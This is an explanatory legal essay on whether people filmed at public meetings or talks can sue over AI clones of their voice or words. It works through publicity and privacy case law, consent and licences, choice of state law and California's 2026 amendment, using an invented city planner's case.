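# The right of publicity and AI imitation: legal claims over voices and words taken from public recordings

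## What the right of publicity protects and how an AI imitation is made

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control certain uses, mainly commercial ones, of their name, voice, image or other marks of identity. In the United States it comes from state law, so its scope varies by state. The best-known disputes involve advertisers who used a famous person's face or voice. Software can now copy anyone's voice from a short clip, so possible claimants also include people who once spoke in public and whose video is still online.

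A claim over an imitation does not depend on the recording having been private. This matters to people who speak at public meetings, because a city normally breaks no law by filming a meeting, and a speaker can seldom say that the video revealed a secret. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining right of publicity*, a claimant typically has to show that the defendant used her identity without consent and for commercial advantage, and that harm followed. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) writes in *Is This Real?* that AI impersonation can "often" violate the right, because synthetic media so often exploit a real person's recognisability. Whether it does in a particular case depends on the state, the use and the defences.

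### From privacy to publicity

The right of publicity began as a branch of privacy law. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters advertising flour. Rijo recounts that the decision caused an outcry and that a year later the state banned the use of a person's name or picture in advertising or trade without written consent.

William Prosser, a scholar of torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue), later sorted the American privacy cases into four kinds. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of the law, uses the same four:

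- unreasonable intrusion upon another person's seclusion
- unreasonable publicity given to another person's private life
- publicity that unreasonably places someone in a false light
- appropriation of someone's name or likeness

Claims for intrusion and for publicity about private life both require something private, so they usually fail when the material comes from a public talk. A false light claim requires a misleading impression. An appropriation claim requires neither. The encyclopedia entry *Privacy and the First Amendment* reproduces Prosser's wording, which defines the wrong as taking a name or likeness "for the defendant's advantage".

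Appropriation was still a personal wrong, though, and a victim could forgive it but could not sell the right to someone else. The commercial version of the right came from *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), a dispute between two chewing-gum makers that reached a federal appeals court in New York. Haelan had contracts with baseball players giving it the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell gum. Topps knew of those contracts but obtained permission from some of the same players and used their pictures too. Topps argued that a man's only legal interest in his picture was a personal right not to have his feelings hurt. On that view, a player could promise not to sue Haelan for using his picture, but he could not give Haelan a right to enforce against a competitor.

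Judge Jerome Frank and one colleague rejected that. Apart from any right of privacy, Frank wrote, "a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph", and he can grant it exclusively. The buyer can then stop a rival who knowingly uses the picture during the term of the grant. Frank thought it didn't matter whether this right was called property. He reasoned that actors and ballplayers usually suffer from not being paid for advertisements rather than from seeing their faces in them, and that the right would earn them little unless they could shut other advertisers out. The third judge agreed only that Topps could be liable for inducing players to break their contracts. The court sent the case back for findings on who had signed what and when.

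Frank's argument starts from people who already have endorsements to sell, so it fits a ballplayer better than a civil servant. But Roberson was not a celebrity either, and the Restatement's wording of the appropriation tort does not mention fame. Frank's reasoning can also extend to someone unknown, because a company that picks their voice and charges customers for it has found a market for that voice, even if the person never looked for one.

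### How a voice clone is made

A voice clone is a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular person, and it can speak words that person never said. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, which combines text with a compact description of the speaker.

The operator first needs reference audio, a clip of the target speaking. If the source is a meeting video, the operator extracts the sound and cuts out everyone else's speech. *Voice cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, which sells the technology, describes a separation step for such recordings. Separation works best when the target talks at some length, and becomes unreliable when people talk over one another.

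Next, a neural network called an encoder turns the clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the speaker sounds. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, describe a cloning model whose embedding has 192 numbers. Developers train encoders so that clips of one person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. Software can then compare two voices, with lists a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

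similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. A middling score is weak evidence that two voices belong to the same person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) paired each of 220 speakers with the most similar other speaker in the pool, and these pairs had an average score of 0.6.

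In the last step, synthesis, a speech model uses the new text and the embedding to predict how the text should sound in that voice, and a component called a vocoder converts the prediction into a waveform. The model's general ability to produce speech comes from recordings of other people, 6.1 million hours of them for ZONOS3-Mini, and the target's clip only steers the output toward the target's voice. This is why ElevenLabs describes a clone as "a representation of a voice, not a recording of it". The output need not contain any audio from the original video.

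Some systems skip the embedding and take the clip itself, with its transcript, as a sample to continue from. Another method, fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters using recordings of the target's speech. In voice conversion, a human performer speaks the lines and software makes the performance sound like the target.

Cloning a voice doesn't take much audio. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) advertises cloning from three seconds of speech, and the team released the model under a licence that allows anyone to use it. ZONOS3-Mini, also openly released, was trained with reference clips of one to 60 seconds and generates speech in real time on a phone. ElevenLabs requires at least ten seconds of audio for its instant clones and recommends one to two minutes. For its fine-tuned "professional" clones, it asks for 30 to 180 minutes. A few remarks at a public meeting would therefore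 be enough for an instant clone, and a long conference talk could be enough for fine-tuning.

Sound quality is a bigger obstacle than the length of the recording. Meeting rooms echo, and microphones sit far from the speaker. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) cloned voices from recordings of spontaneous meetings and played listeners each clone beside the real recording of the same words. Listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS's clone for the real recording in 27.0% of rounds when the system had used the clip and transcript, and in 35.6% when it had used only an embedding of the voice. A perfect clone would have scored about 50%, and the three older systems tested scored 9% or less. There were only three listeners, so the difference between the two Qwen figures may be due to chance. The listeners often noticed flaws outside the voice itself, such as missing background noise,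 missing breaths and an overly steady pace.

Embeddings seem to work better than raw clips when the source recording is messy. On recordings made outside the studio, Clark and colleagues report a speaker-similarity score of 77.3 out of 100 when their model worked from an embedding, against 58.1 when it worked from the raw clip. Genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 79.3. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance, because its developers used the same scoring tool to train it.

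Picking the fake from a pair is also a harder test than most audiences face. Barrington and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary listening, which showed that being obscure does not make a voice hard to copy. They cloned the voices of 220 people recruited online, none chosen for being well known, from two short recordings each, and asked listeners whether two clips came from the same person. The typical listener said yes for 83% of the pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, and for 11% of the pairs from two different but similar-sounding people.

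### How a text clone is made

A text clone is a language model set up to write or answer as a particular person would. Someone who has never published any writing can still be cloned, because speech-recognition software can turn videos of them speaking into transcripts. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, distinguish three ways of building a text clone.

Prompting is the simplest method. The builder pastes samples of the person's words into the model's instructions and asks it to answer in the same manner. One earlier project used two hours of interview transcripts. Retrieval keeps the person's texts in a searchable store. When a user asks a question, the system looks up the most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its parameters so that the style no longer has to be supplied each time.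 Earlier work that Wellyanto and colleagues review found that fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while retrieval did better on a person's opinions and preferences. A business selling someone's advice would have reason to prefer retrieval.

Text clones are less convincing than voice clones, at least when the builder simply gives a model samples of the person's writing. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers after seeing a sample of each reviewer's writing. Most of the models fell short on a measure that compares writing styles. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves, which is closer to plagiarism than to imitation. The study tested models available in January 2026, and newer ones may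 do better.

More source material helps an imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues gave their system ten years of one author's private messages, then had the author's friends and colleagues chat with it and a second partner at once, both unnamed. When the other partner was a friend impersonating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the other partner was the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study doesn't establish how good the clone was. Two public talks would also supply far less material than ten years of messages.

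A company's customers, however, are usually strangers to the person being imitated. One of the earlier studies in the same review found that text clones failed with people who knew the target but did far better with strangers, who have little besides the name on the product to tell them whom it imitates. A cloned voice can identify its owner without a label, but a text clone of an ordinary person usually needs her name. The name also attributes to her whatever the chatbot writes. But in a set of 19 studies that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, models built from more than 500 of a person's survey answers correlated only weakly (0.20) with that person's other responses.

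### The planner's case and the separate acts

We can test each step of the analysis on one invented case. A city planner in California, who is not famous, speaks at a public meeting and later at a conference, and videos of both are online. Three parties use the videos without asking her first.

Company A clones her voice and sells it as a narration voice under an invented name. Company B sells a text clone of her, a chatbot that gives planning advice under her real name. A satirist posts a video in which her cloned voice reads a mock speech.

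"Using the recording" covers several acts, often by different people, and the law treats those acts differently, so whether each one was lawful is a separate question.

| Act | In the planner's case | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Making the recording | The city and the conference organiser film her | Did the filming invade her privacy? |
| Copying it | Someone downloads the videos | Who owns the copyright in the footage? |
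| Training on it | A developer adjusts a model using her speech or transcripts | Do copyright or biometric privacy laws apply? |
| Offering a product | Company A sells the voice, Company B the chatbot | Did the seller use her identity without consent? |
| Publishing an output | The satirist posts the mock speech; a customer of Company A releases a narrated video | Does the output use her identity, and does free speech protect it? |

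She may lose the claim in the top row and still win one in a lower row, because the city's right to film her does not determine whether Company A has a right to sell her voice.

The training row may not apply to an instant clone. ElevenLabs says that instant cloning "does not train or create a custom AI model"; the system only uses the clip, or an embedding of it, when it generates speech. If Company A worked that way, a complaint that it trained a model on the planner's voice could fail on the facts, even though customers would hear much the same product. Computing the embedding is a separate event that matters under statutes regulating voiceprints, which are biometric identifiers derived from a voice.

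The maker of the cloning tool may be yet another party. ElevenLabs allows customers to make a professional clone only of their own voice and runs a verification check, but it acknowledges in its guide that the check cannot guarantee that the recording belongs to the person who uploads it. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home can avoid this check. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, Rijo notes, extends liability beyond the user to those who distribute technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

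## What speaking in public gives up, and what it does not

A person who speaks at a public meeting can seldom object afterwards that strangers saw and heard her, but she has not given them permission to sell an imitation of her. These two rules come from different torts. Defendants in imitation cases have a reason to treat them as one, because older privacy decisions contain sweeping language about what a person loses by appearing in public.

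### The claims that need something private

Intrusion is the easiest claim to rule out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* defines it, in section 652B, as intentionally intruding on someone's solitude, seclusion or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Its examples include forcing a way into a hotel room, looking through an upstairs window with binoculars and tapping a telephone. The wrong is complete once the intruder has looked or listened, even if he publishes nothing. Filming a public council meeting from the back of the chamber does not intrude on anyone's seclusion. Maryland courts have applied the same definition to surveillance and found no liability for watching a person in a public place, as long as the watcher behaves reasonably and unobtrusively.

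A claim for publicity given to private life, under section 652D, fails for a similar reason. The claimant must show that the defendant publicised a private matter, that a reasonable person would find the publicity highly offensive, and that the public had no legitimate concern with the matter. The American Law Institute comments that a defendant may spread more widely whatever the claimant "leaves open to the public eye". In one of its illustrations, a newsreel shows a man walking down the street with a rip in the seat of his trousers, and he has no claim, however embarrassed he is. The Institute adds that a "public officer" cannot sue when the press records or comments on appearances made in that capacity. A planner who presents a zoning proposal to a council is at least close to that description.

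California's best-known example is *Gill v. Hearst Publishing Co.* (1953). In 1947, *Harper's Bazaar* illustrated a short article about love with a Henri Cartier-Bresson photograph of a married couple, the Gills, at the ice cream stand they ran in a Los Angeles market. Mr. Gill had his arm around his wife. The couple sued for invasion of privacy, alleging that they had not known of the picture or agreed to it, as the California Supreme Court recounted in a companion case. Justice Spence wrote for the majority that they had no claim over the photograph alone. He reasoned that they had waived their privacy in the pose by choosing to adopt it in a public market, and that publication merely extended knowledge of the scene "to a somewhat larger public".

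Justice Carter disagreed, arguing that a couple who let a few shoppers see them embrace had not consented to being seen by millions of magazine readers. On the majority's reasoning, a photographer could publish a picture of anyone whose clothes came undone in the street. The objection has some force for an ordinary couple at work. It would not have helped a speaker at a public meeting, though, because Carter treated public officials and lecturers as a separate class whose words and acts always have news or educational value.

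The court still let the Gills amend their complaint to allege that Hearst had agreed to another use of the photograph. In 1949 the *Ladies' Home Journal* had published it with an article that used the couple as an example of the wrong kind of love, and the court had already decided that a publisher could be liable for that combination. The two magazines' uses differed only in the message attached to the photograph. An AI imitation also attaches a new message to a person, so a defendant cannot rely on *Gill* simply by pointing out that the source recording was public.

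Eavesdropping laws seldom help a public speaker either. Section 632 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone taking part. A communication is not confidential if it is made at a public gathering, in a government proceeding open to the public, or where the speakers should expect someone to overhear or record them. The section therefore does not protect the planner's presentation, though it might protect a whispered exchange with a colleague before the meeting if a microphone on the desk picked it up.

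How much privacy a speaker loses depends on what she exposed. According to the American Law Institute, a photograph taken in a private place or stolen from a home still shows a private matter after a newspaper prints it. If a developer needs more audio than two talks provide and adds the planner's leaked voicemails, the developer may face a privacy claim that the talks alone would not have supported.

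### The sound of a voice

Company A might answer that it took only the sound of her voice, which nobody can keep secret. The best authority for that argument is *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about a gambling investigation. A grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges, wanted to identify the speakers in recordings of intercepted conversations, so it summoned about 20 people to read a transcript into a recording device. Dionisio refused, and a judge ordered him into custody until he complied or 18 months had passed. An appeals court sided with him, reasoning that the demand was an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment.

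The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stewart wrote for the Court that the physical characteristics of a voice are "constantly exposed to the public". In his view, people cannot reasonably expect their voices to stay unknown to others, any more than their faces. The content of a particular conversation, however, keeps its protection.

*Dionisio* is a search-and-seizure case under the Fourth Amendment, which limits what the government may do. The dispute was whether making a witness reveal the sound of his voice invaded his privacy. The prosecutors promised to use the recordings only for comparison, and nobody proposed to generate new speech in Dionisio's voice or to sell it.

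Stewart's comparison with faces also works against Company A. Anyone on the street can see an actor's face, but an advertiser who puts that face on a billboard without permission still commits the standard form of appropriation. The decision even helps a claimant, because Stewart treated the voice as an identifying characteristic, like a face or handwriting, and the right of publicity protects identity. Legislatures can also regulate measurements of a voice that anyone may hear, as the voiceprint statutes do.

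### Why an appropriation claim survives

Section 652C of the *Restatement* imposes liability on anyone who "appropriates to his own use or benefit the name or likeness of another". The claimant need not show that anything was private or that the use was highly offensive. The American Law Institute explains that the rule protects a person's interest in "the exclusive use of his own identity", so far as a name or likeness represents it and someone can benefit from using it. Concern for hurt feelings helped bring about the rule, but the Institute describes the right as "in the nature of a property right", which its holder can license exclusively to someone else. The section mentions only names and likenesses, while California's statute also includes voices.

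The benefit does not have to be financial. Most cases involve advertising or something similar, but under the Institute's rule a defendant can also be liable for a non-commercial use that serves his own purposes. Statutes in some states limit liability to commercial uses, which matters more to the satirist than to Company A, whose use is commercial.

The judges in *Gill* left this claim open. After explaining why the photograph alone invaded no one's privacy, Spence added that the Gills had not accused the publisher of using it "for advertising or trade purposes". He was describing the loss of a privacy claim when he wrote that the pose had in effect become "part of the public domain", and he did not decide whether an ice cream company could have put the Gills on its packaging.

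### The human cannonball

The Supreme Court's main decision on the right of publicity arose from a performance in front of a crowd. In an act lasting about 15 seconds, Hugo Zacchini was shot from a cannon into a net some 200 feet away. In 1972 he was performing it at a county fair in Ohio, in a fenced area surrounded by grandstands, and fairgoers paid nothing extra to watch. He asked a television station's freelance reporter, who was carrying a camera, not to film the act. The reporter complied that day but returned the next on his producer's instructions and recorded the whole flight. The station showed it on the 11 o'clock news with friendly commentary telling viewers they really needed to see the act in person.

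Zacchini sued for $25,000 in damages. Ohio's highest court agreed that he had a right of publicity in his performance, and at least assumed that he had not abandoned it by performing at the fair. But it ruled for the station because it read the federal Constitution as protecting news reports on matters of public interest, unless the station actually intended to injure the performer or to take the benefit for some private use. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4 in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977).

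Justice White's majority opinion distinguishes claimants by what they want. The Ohio judges had relied on *Time, Inc. v. Hill*, in which a family complained that a magazine had falsely described their experience. The only way to protect people in that position is to keep the damaging material from the public. An entertainer usually welcomes publicity and wants to be paid for it, so in a right of publicity case, White wrote, "the only question is who gets to do the publishing". Zacchini had asked for damages and had not tried to stop the broadcast, so making the station pay would not deprive viewers of his performance.

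White also compared the right with copyright. The Constitution would not excuse a station that broadcast a copyrighted play without permission, and a state could protect a performer on similar grounds, to encourage people to develop acts worth watching. Anyone who could see the flight free on television would be less willing to pay for it at the fair, so the station had taken the activity by which Zacchini earned his living. White thought this might be the strongest case for a right of publicity, stronger than using an entertainer's fame to sell a product.

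The decision is narrow in ways that matter for AI imitation. The majority held only that the Constitution did not require Ohio to excuse the station, and Ohio remained free to protect the press under its own law. Zacchini still had to prove his loss, and White accepted that Zacchini would recover nothing if the broadcast had made more people want to see the act. It would have been "a very different case" if the station had merely reported that he was performing, with or without his picture. White also noted that Zacchini was not trying to stop the station from staging its own human cannonball act. The dispute concerned a recording of the real performance, so the majority did not have to consider new performances, such as those a voice clone produces.

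Justice Powell, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority's phrase "entire act" was too vague to apply. Several minutes of introductions and safety checks had probably preceded the cannon shot, so perhaps the station had not shown the entire act. An unsure editor might drop the footage, depriving the public of news. Powell would have considered how the station used the film and protected any routine news use that was not a cover for commercial exploitation. Justice Stevens dissented separately, reading the Ohio decision as one about the limits of a state tort.

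The planner cannot rely much on the phrase "entire act", because Company A has not rebroadcast her talk and no one pays to watch her address a council. But under *Zacchini*, a performer does not forfeit the right merely by performing for a crowd, even one that pays nothing extra. Powell's approach would not help Company A, because selling a narration voice is not news. White's economic reasoning supports the planner's claim against Company B more than her claim against Company A. She has never sold narration, but if she gives paid planning advice, a chatbot that offers advice under her name could take her clients.

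### A photograph from a surfing contest

A later case is closer to the re-use of an old public recording. In 1965 LeRoy Grannis photographed a group of surfers at an international championship in Hawaii. More than 30 years later, an employee of the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch bought the picture from him for $100 for a surfing-themed catalogue. Grannis wrote the surfers' names at the bottom, but nobody asked them for permission. The company printed the photograph after a 700-word story about a Californian beach, and on the next two pages it advertised T-shirts exactly like the ones the men had worn at the contest.

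Seven of the surfers sued, and a trial judge ruled for the company without a trial, partly on free speech grounds. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001). Judge Hug, writing for the court, explained that a claimant under California's common law must prove that the defendant used the claimant's identity to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", without the claimant's consent, and that injury resulted. None of these elements depends on whether the defendant's source was a public event.

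The company argued that the photograph illustrated an article about surfing, a matter of public interest. An earlier Californian decision had protected a surfing documentary against a claim by Mickey Dora, a legend of the sport. Hug distinguished that case because Dora's influence on surfing was the point of the film, whereas the catalogue used the plaintiffs essentially as "window-dressing". It did not explain who they were or connect them with the story before the photograph, and it gave the wrong place and date for the picture.

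The same comparison helps distinguish between uses of the planner's videos. A documentary about a zoning dispute that includes her testimony uses her because of what she did. Company A uses her voice to narrate subjects she has no connection to. But the catalogue named the surfers, while Company A's customers see only an invented name, so the planner would first have to show that people recognise her. The surfers also won only the right to a trial.

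### News, art and street scenes

Many uses of a public appearance are lawful without permission. The Ohio Court of Appeals (1990), quoting a draft of the Institute's commentary, noted that nobody appropriates the value of a name "by mere mention of it", or by referring to it in connection with legitimate mention of the person's public activities. The Digital Media Law Project, which publishes legal guidance for online writers, says that most states make an exception for news, but warns writers never to use a person's name or photograph in advertising without permission.

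The protection extends to work with no news value. Cartier-Bresson's photograph of the Gills reported no event, and the court classed it as entertainment, but Spence held that the guarantees of free expression protected entertainment as fully as news. He reasoned that if everyone could veto pictures of themselves, no magazine could lawfully publish a photograph of a parade or a street scene. A filmmaker who puts the planner's real testimony into a film about the city can use that argument. It is harder to extend to a synthetic voice, because the photograph showed something the Gills had really done.

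### Whether speaking in public amounts to consent

If the planner agreed to the imitation, her claim fails, because she must prove that she did not consent. Company A may argue that she agreed by her conduct, since she knew about the cameras, spoke anyway and could have guessed that the video would go online.

A person who speaks into a microphone in front of a camera accepts that others will watch, quote and criticise her. But consent in tort law generally covers only the act agreed to and acts that are substantially the same, and generating new speech in her voice is a different act from replaying what she said. She also had little choice about being recorded at the council meeting, because California's open-meeting law, the Brown Act, allows anyone who attends a public session of a local council to record it. If presenting to the council is part of her job, she could hardly have stayed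 silent.

In New York the argument would barely get started, because the law that the state passed after the Roberson case requires written consent.

Zacchini had told the reporter not to film, and Justice White relied on the station's knowledge of that objection. Few speakers at a public meeting will object to being recorded, but their silence is not consent to being cloned. A speaker who discovers a clone of herself still has good reason to object promptly in writing, because the seller could not then plausibly claim it thought she had agreed.

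In a pending lawsuit, David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, accuses Google of imitating his voice for the podcast host in its NotebookLM product. He makes the broadest version of the speaker's argument in paragraph 70 of his complaint, *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), where he asserts a "critical and legally significant difference" between letting the public hear content and allowing a company to harvest it "for commercial AI development". No court has adopted this argument in the case. In July, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California returned the case to state court without deciding Google's motion to dismiss (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026).

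Greene's distinction is sound on consent, since a speaker who invites people to listen has not licensed them to build a product. The distinction is less useful for identifying what the defendant did wrong. A developer could harvest thousands of talks and sell a voice that resembles none of the speakers. That might raise other legal problems, but it would be hard to say that the product used any one speaker's identity.

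### Speaker releases and replica contracts

A signed release is better evidence of consent than conduct, but its scope depends on its wording. A conference organiser may ask speakers for permission to record a talk, post it, edit it and use extracts to promote the event. That permission would cover a highlights reel with the planner's voice in it, but would not naturally cover software that produces sentences she never spoke. A broader release might let the organiser, and anyone to whom it transfers the rights, use her name, voice and likeness in any medium for any purpose. If she signed a release like that and Company A bought the organiser's rights, the company has a serious defence. If Company A only downloaded the video, the release normally gives it no rights, because it is not a party to that contract.

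California and New York have limited what such wide clauses can achieve. California's AB 2602, which added section 927 to the state's Labor Code, covers contracts for personal or professional services. It concerns digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-made versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, and it applies to new performances by a replica from January 1, 2025. A clause that permits a replica is unenforceable for those performances if all of the following are true:

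- the clause allows the replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person
- the clause does not describe the intended uses of the replica with reasonable specificity
- the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement that covers them

A missing description does not make the clause unenforceable if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording or performance. New York's General Obligations Law has a very similar rule, which also applies from the start of 2025.

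Legislators had actors in mind, but a paid conference speech is also a professional service. Suppose the organiser's standard form lets it use the planner's voice in any way it likes, and the following year it has a clone of her voice deliver the opening speech. The clause would probably fail because she would otherwise have given that speech herself, the form describes no particular use, and she had no lawyer or union.

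Company A's narration voice fits less well, because the planner would not otherwise have been narrating audiobooks. A chatbot that produces only text falls outside the definition of a digital replica. Even when a clause fails, this only removes a defence, and the planner must still prove appropriation or some other wrong.

### Platform terms and open licences

When a city or a conference posts a video, it accepts the platform's terms. YouTube's standard terms give the platform a broad licence to copy, adapt and show uploads in connection with its service. The planner does not agree to those terms by appearing on screen, and the city cannot license a right that belongs to her. Her position is weaker if she posts a talk on her own channel, because she then grants the licence herself. But permission for a platform to host and adapt a video is not obviously permission for an unrelated company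 to sell her voice. The answer could be different if the terms expressly allowed synthetic versions of users' voices.

Creative Commons licences cause more confusion because they do give strangers permission. An organiser who posts a talk under the Attribution licence allows anyone to copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the source. But version 4.0 of the licence covers copyright and similar rights, and expressly does not license publicity or privacy rights.

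A photographer can license a picture without the consent of the person in it, as happened in a 2007 dispute. Virgin Mobile's Australian business found a photograph of a Texas teenager, Alison Chang, on the photo-sharing site Flickr and used it in an advertising campaign. The photographer had posted it under a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use, but Chang had not agreed to any use of it. The Digital Media Law Project calls this "a clearly commercial use of her likeness". A federal court in Texas dismissed the family's lawsuit because it had no jurisdiction over the Australian company, so it never decided whether the licence was a defence.

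If the speaker herself grants the licence under version 4.0, she agrees not to assert her own publicity rights, but only so far as others need this to use the copyright permission. If the planner had released her conference video on those terms, Company A could argue that a clone is an adaptation of it. She could reply that the synthetic speech contains no audio from the video, so the company needed no copyright permission to generate it and her promise does not apply. But the company did copy the video to obtain its reference clip, which weakens her reply.

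### Permission from the recording's owner

The copyright in a video usually belongs to whoever made it, while the right of publicity belongs to the person who appears in it. Abercrombie & Fitch had paid the photographer, but the surfers could still sue. Similarly, paying the conference organiser for the footage alone would protect Company A against a copyright claim by the organiser, but not against the planner's claim.

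Likewise, if the planner licensed Company A to clone her voice, the company would still need a lawful way to copy the organiser's video. Owning an archive of meeting videos also does not by itself entitle the city to build a talking assistant that sounds like her.

### The planner's two videos

The planner has no realistic claim over the filming of either talk. The key document for her claim against Company A is whatever she signed for the conference. If it covers only the recording and promotion of her talk, or if Company A never acquired the organiser's rights, the company has neither her consent nor a defence based on the public setting. Relying on the council video would not help the company either, because the city had no right to license her voice.

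Company B can also argue that the planner said everything in its database in public. That would be a good defence for a searchable archive that quotes her remarks and attributes them to her, because such an archive only reports her public activities. But the chatbot answers new questions under her name, and she never agreed to lend her name to advice she did not give.

The satirist doesn't have the planner's consent either, but may not need it. Under the Institute's approach to privacy, an official has to put up with comment on her public appearances, even unfavourable comment. The mock speech is such a comment, but it is also a realistic imitation, so the satirist's defence will depend on free speech law and on whether viewers can tell that the planner never gave the speech.

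## Find which law applies and whom it protects

The United States has no general federal right of publicity. People rely instead on what Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, calls a "patchwork" of state publicity and privacy laws. The planner therefore has to work out which state's law governs her claim, and the answer can decide the case. Tennessee's statute expressly covers simulated voices, while New York's does not mention them. A claim that meets California's filing deadline may also be too late in New York.

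### Home state and place of use

American courts use different tests to choose between state laws, but in publicity cases they usually give a lot of weight to the claimant's domicile, the state where a person lives and means to stay. For material published in several states at once, the American Law Institute's restatement on conflicts between state laws suggests starting with the law of the claimant's home state, as long as the material also appeared there. New York courts reach a similar result because they treat publicity rights as personal property, which the law of the owner's home state governs. When the film star Ginger Rogers, who lived in Oregon, sued in New York over the title of a Fellini film, the federal appeals court in *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989) looked to Oregon law for the publicity claim. California courts compare the interests of the states involved and apply the law of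 the state whose policy would suffer more if its law were not applied.

A legislature can limit a statute to conduct inside the state, so the place of use matters. New York's statute applies to uses within New York, and Indiana's applies to events in Indiana even if the person whose identity was used lives elsewhere. Such limits seldom rule out a state's statute for an online product sold nationally, since customers use it across the country.

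Because the planner lives in California and Company A's customers include Californians, California law would probably govern her claim even if the company had its offices in Texas. Her argument for applying California law would be weaker if the company had no customers there. A speaker release may name a state whose law applies, but that clause would not bind a company that only downloaded the video.

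### Four states compared

The table describes California's statute as the governor signed it in September 2026, New York's after its 2021 amendment, and Tennessee's and Illinois's after their 2024 amendments. Legislatures amend these statutes often, so anyone about to sue should check for later changes.

| | California | New York | Tennessee | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes covered | Statute: name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness. Common law: identity more broadly | Name, portrait, picture, voice | Name, photograph, voice, likeness | Any attribute that identifies the person, including name, image and voice |
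| Does an imitation count? | Common law: yes, at least for well-known voices. Statute: digital replicas from January 1, 2027 | The text on living people does not say; a court has let claims over AI clones proceed | Yes, "voice" includes a simulation | Yes, with express rules on digital replicas since January 1, 2025 |
| Fame or commercial value needed? | Not under the statute for the living; commercial value for the dead | Not for the living; commercial value or a performing career for the dead | No | No |
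| Purpose required | Statute: products, advertising or sales. Common law: any advantage to the user | Advertising or trade | Advertising, sales or fundraising; also knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness public | Sales, advertising or fundraising; also knowingly making public a recording that contains an unauthorised replica |
| Protection after death | 70 years | 40 years, if the person died domiciled in New York | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | 50 years |
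| Time limit for suing | 2 years | 1 year | The Act sets none; general limits apply | 1 year, according to a state appeals court |

### California's gap and the 2026 amendment

California gives a living person a statutory claim and a common-law claim. The statute, *Civil Code section 3344* (Public.Law, version in force during 2026), applies to anyone who "knowingly" uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without prior consent. The use must be on or in products or goods, or for advertising or selling goods or services. The statute does not require the person to be famous. It exempts uses in news, public affairs and sports broadcasts or accounts, and in political campaigns.

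Company B falls within that text already. It uses the planner's name to sell advice, and "name" is the first item on the list.

A claim against Company A is harder to make. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court read "voice" in section 3344 to mean a person's actual voice, so hiring a soundalike did not violate the statute. The singer Bette Midler won under the common law, but the court framed its rule around a professional singer with a distinctive and widely known voice. This left people like the planner without clear protection against imitation. The statute protected unknown people but, on that reading, did not cover imitation, and the leading common-law case concerned a star.

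California closed much of the gap on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1111. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), adds one sentence to section 3344: "a voice or likeness includes a digital replica". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026) sets out the definition that the sentence borrows from section 3344.1, the state's statute on the dead. A digital replica there has these features:

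- it is a computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation
- people can readily identify it as the voice or visual likeness of an individual
- it is embodied in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission
- the individual did not actually perform or appear in that work, or did so but someone has materially altered the fundamental character of the performance

The definition excludes authorised remixing and remastering. It does not require fame, so a planner whose colleagues would recognise her voice at once has a much better argument than she had under *Midler*. A human soundalike falls outside the definition because no computer generated the voice, so a claim over one depends on the common law.

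A voice model stored on a server is arguably not yet "embodied" in a recording or a transmission, which could matter to Company A. But the demonstration clips on the company's sales page are clearly embodied in one, and the company uses them to sell its service.

SB 1111 contains no start date. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1111* (2026) lists it as a non-urgency bill, and such bills ordinarily take effect on the following January 1, so the new wording should apply from January 1, 2027. If Company A made all its sales in 2026, the planner could argue that the statute covered replicas all along, because the official digest describes the bill as one that "would clarify" the existing claim. Company A would answer that *Midler* held otherwise nearly four decades ago. I think most courts would find Company A's argument stronger, at least on "voice".

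The amendment also removes a presumption that favoured employers. Under the old text, if an employee's photograph or likeness was only incidental to an employer's publication, the law presumed the employer had not knowingly used it without consent. Once the new text applies, a city that uses a clone of one of its planners in promotional material will no longer start with that presumption.

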